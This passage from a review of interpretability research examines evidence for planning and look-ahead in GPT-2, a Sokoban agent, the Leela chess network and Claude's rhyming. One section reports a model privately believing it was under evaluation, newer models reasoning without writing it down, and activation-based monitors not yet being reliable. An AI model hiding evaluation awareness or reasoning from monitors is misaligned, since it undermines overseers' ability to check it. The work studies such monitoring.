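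Linear probes found the sines in the ordinary models' activations. The probes could not have computed them from the raw numbers, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰ for numbers drawn from this distribution. Few probing studies can so completely rule out their main artefact, which is that the probe computes the feature itself.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with each method, and its average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier activations scored 5.33. Using earlier activations therefore reduced the error by 2.05, and pre-caching accounted for only 0.12 of that, about 6%. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. Those models had ordinary training before the myopic training,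 so some of their pre-caching may have survived. All the training texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation, and the models were very small by current standards.

Pre-caching is not the same as planning, because a network can store a sine for later without considering any action. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" either way, so "Austin" has not shaped the words that lead up to it.

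Planning can also happen without pre-caching. If a model internally represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a", representing the later word has helped it choose the very next one. Myopic training would reward that as much as ordinary training does, so the small difference between the two for GPT-2 is weak evidence against planning, even in models of that size.

### How far ahead, and along how many paths

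Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how far ahead a model's computations reach and whether they cover more than one possible continuation. They were worried that probes do too much of the work themselves, so they used a second network to compress sets of activations into a limited number of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between two sets of codes:

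I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The result depends partly on how the second network compresses the activations, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare results only within the same experiment.

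They trained small language models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued sequences that followed a made-up grammar. The activations from reading the prompt shared the most information with the model's state when it chose the next token. Ten tokens later, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth of that. In the second task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of points, and the model had to write out a path from start to goal. Here the shared information did not decline steadily. On short paths, with two points between start and goal, the prompt activations held more information about the second point than about the first.

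This could mean that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also suggest that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the last point. If so, the model might get that point almost directly from the prompt, with very little look-ahead.

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For problems that the model solved, the researchers measured how much information the prompt activations contained about the correct path it did not write, and divided this by the amount about the decoy. On short paths the ratio was 7.6 for a model trained in the usual way and 6.3 for one trained to predict several tokens at once. On longer paths the ratios were 1.5 and 1.8, respectively. The decoy is a good baseline because its connections were also in the prompt, so encoding the prompt alone would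 not obviously favour the unused path.

The models had therefore probably computed something about which points lead to the goal, but that is less than search. Both correct paths were equally good, so their consequences gave the model no reason to prefer either. The model should have rejected the decoy, and its activations held less information about the decoy than about the correct paths. We might expect a model that compared routes and discarded the bad one to represent the bad one too, at least for a while. A model that only marked every point connected to the goal would also produce ratios above one.

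### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its designer chose to look for. Some newer tools describe activations in words, without a list of possible answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other predicts the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the original activations.

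Anthropic used this method when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods. Such checks are important because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The model that writes the descriptions is also a far more powerful probe than any in the table of baselines. If the activations encode the first line of a poem, it might add a rhyme of its own to the description.

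The Jacobian lens leaves less room for this. It translates activations into words with a single linear map per layer, computed by averaging the model's own gradients over many positions in text. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor results and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. But an average over many texts may still be inaccurate for a particular text.

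Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if some of its descriptions are wrong, because people can investigate what it flags, but a single description cited as evidence that a model was planning has to be right.

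## Altering a decoded plan in a puzzle-playing network

A probe can find information about the future that has little effect on what a network does, as Hanna and Ameisen's animal test showed. The most direct way to find out whether a decoded plan guides a network is to alter the plan and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies some of a network's activations from one run into another. Suppose a network pushes a box left on one board and right on another, and copying the activations for a single square from the first run into the second makes it push the second box left too. Those activations must carry something that affects the direction, which might be a plan or might be the position of a wall. The two boards should therefore differ as little as possible apart from the best move, and copying activations from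 squares that shouldn't matter should have no effect.

Steering means adding a chosen direction w to the activations h, usually with a strength α:

h′ = h + αw

This tests a more specific claim, because the researcher picks w to represent one future, such as a box leaving a given square to the left, and can predict what the network should do next. But any large enough change will alter the network's behaviour, so researchers need to compare w with random directions of the same size, try several strengths, and count only the behaviour they predicted.

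Ablation removes some activations, for example by replacing them with zeros or their averages over many inputs. It shows whether the network depends on those activations but not what they do, since a planner would also fail without the activations that encode the puzzle's walls. The natural control is to ablate the same number of activations elsewhere. A small effect is hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may hold the same information.

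### A map of future moves

Researchers have applied these methods most thoroughly to the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues trained. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of an 8 × 8 board. The team guessed that such a network would store its plans square by square, and trained probes to predict two things about each square. One is whether the agent will step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, which way. Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never.

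A probe that reads the activations of a single square has only 160 weights, 32 for each answer. On the second layer, these probes reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions of a box push. A probe that received only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, but this baseline is very weak because nobody could tell from one square where a box will go. With a patch of nine squares, the baseline rose to about 0.4, while the probes on activations reached 0.93 or 0.94. The network had evidently brought information from the rest of the board to each square.

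The network's plan is more like a set of arrows drawn on the board than a timed list of moves, such as left next, then up, then right. Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all of a layer's activations at once. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes on the board itself. The arrows don't directly give the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes.

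The decoded arrows become more accurate when the network gets extra computation before it moves. It runs its layers three times per step, so making it wait for five steps adds 15 runs, or ticks. Over 1,000 levels, the arrows decoded from all three layers matched the agent's later moves better with each successive tick. In a 2024 study of a similar network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the match improved by 0.96 points per step while the agent paced in a loop, compared with 0.60 points at similar times in other levels. A rough first guess that gradually settles could produce the same improvement, so we need to know why the arrows change.

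### Routes that fail

Bush and colleagues give several examples in which the arrows change for what looks like a good reason. In one, the arrows first lead a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get behind it to push it further or reach another box on the far side. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target, then one route changes to lead to a free target.

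The researchers also changed the board during play. When they put a wall across a decoded route, the arrows changed to go around it in all five examples they give. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. They designed these levels by hand and chose which examples to present, so the examples don't show how often the network revises a plan in ordinary play.

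To test this more systematically, the researchers made 80 levels of the corridor puzzle for each of several corridor lengths, from 2 squares to 14. The network solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra thinking steps. To do as well, it needed two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. The decoded arrows suggest why. In the longest corridors, they initially show the greedy push. While the agent waits, a path grows backwards from the box at the far end. When the path reaches the entrance, the arrows for the first push change so that the agent moves the first box out of the way.

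Slow perception could also make long corridors harder, and the two explanations are difficult to separate in this network. The information that travels along the corridor appears to represent a route the agent could take, so its arrival at the entrance is itself a form of look-ahead.

### Forcing a longer route

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent itself has to walk to the boxes, and in others it has to push a box to a target. The trained network takes the short route in both. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by using the probes' own weights as steering directions. If g is a square's activations, adding w_k, the probe's weights for answer k, raises the score for that answer by the squared length of w_k:

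w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + |w_k|²

At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to each square of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had gone that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers tested 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. They repeated everything with five separately trained sets of probes. For comparison, they also intervened with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

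| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because the researchers changed every square of the short route, and disturbing those squares may be enough to send the agent the other way, whatever the vector represents. Their results also varied widely. The standard deviations for the agent's route were 33 to 38 points, so some vectors must have worked in most levels and others in hardly any. The probe vectors still had a much larger effect in most of the table. Their effect is least convincing for boxes at the first layer and clearest for boxes at the third.

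When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and only encouraged the long route, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Much of the success with the agent's route therefore came from discouraging the short one.

A probe will show a new plan on squares where researchers have just added the probe's own weights, so changes on those squares prove nothing. Changes on unedited squares are better evidence. In the examples that Bush and colleagues give, the researchers edited only the beginning of the long route, but arrows also appeared along the rest of it. If the vectors had merely pushed the agent's next move, there would be no reason to expect those additional arrows.

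Another experiment tested look-ahead more directly, using 200 corridor levels that the network could not solve without thinking time. The researchers edited the network's representation of the square at the corridor's entrance by adding the vector for the agent stepping through that square into the corridor. This vector represents a later move and doesn't specify where the first box should go. In the second layer, the edit was highly effective at making the network solve levels it otherwise failed. An edit at the same layer that directly promoted pushing the first box aside worked no better than adding a random vector. Representing the later step therefore changed the network's current push, as look-ahead requires.

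All of these levels were simple and handmade, and Taufeeque and colleagues criticised the study for that. They tested steering on about 24,000 cases from hard levels in the standard collection. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen value α, where p is the probe's weights for the direction they wanted:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / |p|²

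They also set the scores for the other answers to zero. The box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, and the agent probe in only 7.1%. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rates were 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe.

The network often resisted changes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. It may have evaluated the new route and rejected it because of its predicted result, or it may have learned a rule against pushing boxes into walls, which requires no prediction about the rest of the route. The low figures for the agent probe have a simpler explanation: while the agent is pushing a box, the box's route determines where the agent goes, so a separate plan for the agent matters mainly when it is walking freely. In the levels Bush and colleagues used to test the agent's route, the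 agent had a long free walk, so their success rates of over 90% would not apply to most moves in an ordinary game.

They also looked for a link during training by saving a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the arrows and how many more of 1,000 levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together. This is weaker evidence than steering, because many abilities improve early in training whether or not they depend on one another. A more specific finding is that the copies whose arrows improved during the thinking steps were also the ones that solved more levels because of those steps.

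### How the network builds a route

Steering shows that the arrows matter but not how the network produces them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights to find out in *Interpreting learned search*. Their network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. They labelled 59 of these channels path channels. A high activation for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right, and there are similar channels for the other directions and for the agent. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others, the long-term channels, cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

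The network updates these channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Leaving out two of the directions and many details, the update for the "box right" channel R at column x and row y is roughly

R(x, y) ← squash[ a·R(x−1, y) + b·R(x+1, y) + t·D(x, y−1) − c·D(x, y) + s(x, y) ]

where D is the "box down" channel, rows count downwards, and "squash" keeps the result within limits. The last term, s, comes from the board. It is positive next to boxes and targets, where routes begin, and negative at walls. The term with a extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with b extends it backwards from a target. The term with t lets a box that has been moving down turn right. It is smaller than a and b, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

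The same sum also removes bad routes. If there is a wall at x + 1, then R(x+1, y) is negative, and the term with b lowers R(x, y). At the next tick, the lower R(x, y) reduces R(x−1, y), and so on back along the route. In one large level, a route grew backwards from the target, went straight on at a junction, then turned and hit a wall. The negative activation spread back towards the junction and weakened the choice made there. Another branch grew in its place and joined the route coming from the box.

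To test this account, the researchers forced the activations at the wall positive. The route stayed and went through the wall. They then repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a route had faded next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, including competition between directions.

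The term with c represents this competition. An active "down" at a square suppresses "right" at the same square, and vice versa, so a small difference grows until only one direction stays active. The researchers call this winner-takes-all. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes remained.

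The researchers used an ablation to test how much the network relies on what the path channels store. They replaced a group of channels' activations with those the network would have produced from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This keeps what the channels can compute immediately but erases what they have built up over earlier steps.

| Channels without their stored information | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
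|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they involve the same number of channels. Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the others. The other channels still matter somewhat, and they include 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

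Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing with probes. It succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probes. Editing channels that hold only the next action succeeded about 99% of the time, but this isn't evidence of planning, because those channels feed directly into the output.

The strongest support for this account is that it helped researchers fix one of the network's failures. On boards much larger than those in training, the network fails some easy levels. The researchers saw the path activations fade as routes got longer, so they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend them by 1.2. This raised the largest size at which the network could solve a long zig-zag level from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed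 path channels and extension kernels, so the mechanism is not unique to one training run.

### What the network evaluates

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent forms a plan, evaluates it by predicting its consequences, and is guided by it. The evidence for the first and third is strong. As for the second, the extension kernels encode where a box will be after each push, and a wall far along a route can change the choice at a junction many squares earlier. A rule that reacted only to the squares around the box could not respond to that distant wall. The network therefore predicts consequences, at least for whether a route is possible.

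It is less clear that the network compares the value of different routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with a box that could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They gave the network a starting state in which each route was missing only two squares. The network completed both routes and then kept the longer one, because the longer route's activation was stronger on arrival. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short one. The network normally chooses short routes because it finishes them sooner, and nothing in the path channels appears to count their length. Every extra step reduces the reward, so a planner that compared expected rewards would choose the short route in both cases.

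This explains some disagreement over whether to call the process search. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues counted a process as search only if it selects the plan with the highest predicted value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, partly because they could not find a representation of each plan's value. A year later, *Interpreting learned search* described the path activations as analogous to a value function and presented the network as a real mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues have since retitled that paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Its new abstract describes "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and doesn't mention search or a value function.

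The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The network produces competing routes, drops those that run into obstacles and keeps the one with the strongest activations. This is search in a limited sense, because the network generates alternatives and can eliminate one on the basis of a predicted failure. But when two routes both work, the one with stronger activations need not be the one with the better result.

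The account also explains single routes better than whole solutions. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network handles each box separately, but solving a level often depends on the order in which the agent moves the boxes. They report that the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first to save steps. They can't explain what determines when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which route the network picks, for no reason they could find. Some of the most demanding planning in Sokoban may happen in these unexplained parts, or the network may use learned rules of thumb instead.

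### An unusually convenient network

This network was unusually easy to study. Its activations have the same layout as the board, so a plan for a square is stored at or near that square, and a probe with 160 weights can find it. There are only four directions, and everyone agrees on the goal. Bush and colleagues could guess what a plan would look like before they had seen one. They acknowledge that their method assumes the network stores information by location and that linear probes can read it. They also acknowledge that the assumption about location will not hold for every agent.

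The layout may also make planning itself easier to learn. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on its neighbours, and the network's kernels connect neighbouring squares. Extending a route by one square therefore requires little beyond the network's usual computation. A model-free network learning to plan in Sokoban is weak evidence that one would learn to plan in tasks where actions don't map naturally onto a grid.

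Bush and colleagues also tested less specialised networks. One had 24 blocks of layers and no memory from one step to the next. Its box arrows became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its agent arrows up to about the sixteenth, as if it refined the plan from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. But steering worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate. In a nine-layer recurrent network, the probes read box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering those routes was much more effective at layer 6. A plan can be easiest to read in one layer and have the most influence in another, so researchers who test only the layer with the best probe may miss where the plan matters most.

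These networks still process the board as a grid, so results from them don't show that the methods work without one. A language model has no squares where researchers could look for the third step of a plan, and that step could be a word, a command or an intention that takes many words to carry out. If probes like these found nothing in a language model, the model might have no plan, or it might store one in a form that nobody had thought to look for.

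## Checking whether look-ahead decides the move in a chess network

Chess is also played on a board, so researchers can look for a future move at the square where it will happen. They have most closely studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program built to win games rather than to test ideas about planning. Leela normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, but in most of the experiments researchers switch the search off, and the network picks a move in a single forward pass.

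The network still plays strong chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that a slightly smaller version earned ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess without search. Those ratings are below those of the best human players but far above those of most amateurs. A chess network from Google DeepMind reached a rating of 2895 without search, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

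### Imitating a search

A person who played this well would almost certainly be looking ahead, but the network might not be, because a search program looked ahead for it during training.

In the training games, the network gives each legal move a a probability P(a), and the search uses these probabilities to decide what to explore. The search counts its visits N(a) to each move and keeps an average Q(a) of how good the positions beyond it look. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

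Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Good moves end up with most of the visits. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, training then pushes P(a) towards the move's share of the visits, N(a) / Σ N(b). If the search visits a knight move 600 times out of 800, the target for that move is 0.75.

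This is close to background planning. Other chess networks, such as the one in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), learn from Stockfish, a conventional search program. A network can't memorise an answer for every position, because new positions come up in nearly every game. But it could learn to recognise patterns that tend to go with good results, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. It could also learn to trace future moves itself, since that would help it predict what the search will find.

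We can't tell which of these happened from playing strength. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Leela network, running without search, on checkmate puzzles. Its accuracy was 99.6% when the mate took one turn, 97.0% when it took two and 70.7% when it took five. Accuracy would fall in this way if the network could look only a few moves ahead, but also if it relied on patterns and longer mates had less recognisable patterns.

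### Patching the square of a later move

In what follows, each turn by either player counts as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple patterns would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved but that were difficult for a much smaller chess network. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, which makes sense only because a black pawn has to capture it and White can then checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

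For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each board on which the winning move no longer worked. They added or removed a pawn, or moved one other piece, and kept changes that made Leela largely abandon the move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. The smaller network should usually respond too if a change makes a move bad for an obvious reason, so this left changes whose importance is hard to spot.

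They then copied Leela's activations for one square at a time from the altered board into its run on the original board. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons.

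| Patched square | Fall in log odds | A probability of 50% becomes | A probability of 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the third move lands | 1.88 | 13% | 58% |
| The most influential other square | 0.55 | 37% | 84% |

The important square also changed from layer to layer. In early layers it was the square that differed between the two boards, in middle layers the square where the third move would land, and in late layers the square where the first move would land. Information about the third move therefore seems to reach the first move's square partway through the network.

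Jenner and colleagues found one route by which information travels from the third move's square to the first move's square. Leela is a transformer, like a language model, but it has one position for each of the 64 squares instead of one for each token. Its attention heads move information between squares, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of numbers that set how much each square takes from every other. In one head in layer 12, the number linking the third move's square to the first move's square was often the largest in the table. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

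Another experiment is relevant to whether the network predicts consequences. Some attention heads mainly link squares that a particular type of piece can move between. The researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. If the third move brings a rook to h4, this hides what a rook on h4 would attack. In 60% of puzzles with more than three moves, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

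A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The researchers had chosen puzzles in which the opponent has only one sensible reply, so a strong player could also predict the third move from the board. The probe result is useful mainly alongside the patching, because it shows that the activations specify which move will be played on the square that patching showed to matter.

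### What the puzzles leave open

The evidence for look-ahead is strong in these positions, but the positions are unusual. Jenner and colleagues kept only about 2.5% of the puzzles they started with, all of which Leela solved. It made sense to exclude unsolved puzzles, because a network that fails a puzzle may never have represented the best line. But the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, or what happens inside it when it makes a mistake.

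Sacrifices are also over-represented. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a piece the player has given up. In the original collection, they do so in 47% of puzzles. When the two squares differed, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the single number in the layer 12 head mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The route through that head may be a specialised mechanism for sacrifices.

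A sophisticated pattern detector could also explain some of the results. Suppose the network has learned that a knight sacrifice near the king tends to work when a rook can reach an open line beside the king. The square h4 would be part of that pattern, and patching it would lower the network's rating of the sacrifice. The network would still be using information about a possible later move, which is enough for look-ahead, but it might not be working out the position that follows.

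The experiments also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they tested for look-ahead but not for search.

### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved on the third move, and weak when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The same pattern held for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh, so the network may be reusing one mechanism at different distances. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its square had only a small effect and a probe predicted it only slightly better than a probe on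 a random network.

The layer 12 head mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the remaining puzzles. Cruz also found that probes could predict the opponent's replies, which fills a gap in the earlier evidence because a player who looks ahead has to consider those replies. However, patching the squares of those replies had little effect. Cruz acknowledges that none of these experiments can distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

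To test whether the network considers more than one line of play, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave two first moves similar probabilities and each led to a clear third move. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles qualified, and Cruz reported results for groups of 36 to 111. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The two lines didn't seem to exchange information in the layer 12 head.

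The two lines don't need to exchange information to compete. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the rest. If each first move's score depends on what follows it, choosing the highest score is already a simple comparison of the lines. The experiment therefore gives some support for search. But it used positions where the network favored both lines about equally, so it can't show that the network rejects a line because it predicts a bad result.

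Lin and colleagues found further signs that the newer network handles rival moves separately. They broke its computations down into thousands of simpler features and, for each of its top two moves, identified the 100 that affected the move most. On average, 7.05% of all the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the rival move. However, the network's output layer scores each move from its starting and ending squares, so some separation would probably appear even in a network that didn't look ahead.

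In one of their examples, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, far from the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

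Sandmann and colleagues showed that this kind of mistake is common in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and passes an earlier layer's activations directly to the network's output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In a tournament between these shortened versions, the one that stopped before the last of the 15 layers was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268.

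The last layer therefore improves play a great deal overall, but sometimes it makes it worse. The researchers found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right first move was the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the end. All met difficulty criteria similar to those in the earlier study, and the network could find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been made.

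| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Best accuracy of probes for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of the right move before the last layer | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the right move at the output | 16% | 80% |

A move can rank first at one of many layers by luck, so the researchers checked whether look-ahead had put it there. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Patching that square again had an unusually large effect, passing this test in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could check. The link in the layer 12 head also still worked. In one forgotten mate in two, removing it cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still supported the winning move, but not enough to make the network choose it.

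The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the layer 12 link displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing all the other links in that head did so in 9.8%. Removing both the layer 12 link and a similar link in another head displaced it in 44.4%. This is direct evidence that look-ahead was needed for the right answer in roughly 900 of the 8,648 puzzles. The true number is probably higher, since the information can take other routes.

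The researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move, so its errors don't come from what training rewards.

### A preference for safe play

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

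To measure this, they used scores from an old version of Stockfish for features of a position such as the safety of the king or the opponent's threats. For each layer they calculated the average change in a score,

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, c is the score, and the sum runs over the legal moves. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

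The researchers then calculated which direction in the activations most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the network in the opposite direction just before the last layer. They chose the layer and steering strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same settings, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less.

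This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% doesn't measure how many solutions look-ahead had found. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should help. Steering also solved 34.4% of the separate set of puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their directions simply promoted certain types of move, and found that this explained only part of the effect. They also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but did the steering and patching experiments on only one network.

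In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network estimates a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it plays. But it makes these estimates only when researchers input the resulting positions. On the original board, its average estimated winning chance is 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% once the right move is on the board. The network may therefore represent the winning line without fully representing that the line wins. Sandmann and colleagues suggest instead that the first estimate reflects how the network itself would continue, and it usually wouldn't play the winning move.

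A network can look ahead and still not act on the result. Someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism in solved puzzles and assumed that it decides the move would have made the wrong prediction thousands of times. A missed mate in two also doesn't show that the network never represented the mate. Researchers who find a plan representation should therefore also test it on cases where the network chooses badly, and measure its effect on the final choice as well as on later activations.

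The full program makes these mistakes much less often. When Sandmann and colleagues switched Leela's search back on, Leela played the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

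## Testing whether language models plan the words they write

Rhyming verse partly makes up for the fact that text has no board on which researchers could look for a later word. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the end of its first line, so researchers know roughly where that word will come and how it has to sound.

A language model could improvise the second line, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only near the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. In forward planning, the model represents a later word before reaching it, and this representation causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose earlier words that lead up to the planned one.

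Researchers need evidence of both forward and backward planning. A model may carry the sound "-ight" along from the first line but use it only at the last word, so the words in between don't lead up to the rhyme. Words can also lead up to a rhyme by accident, since a line about birds makes "sing" likely whether or not the model chose it early. Together, forward and backward planning amount to look-ahead, but not necessarily to search.

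### A rabbit at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised its rhymes.

To see how the model chose "rabbit", the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit", then changed those features in the original model to check the result.

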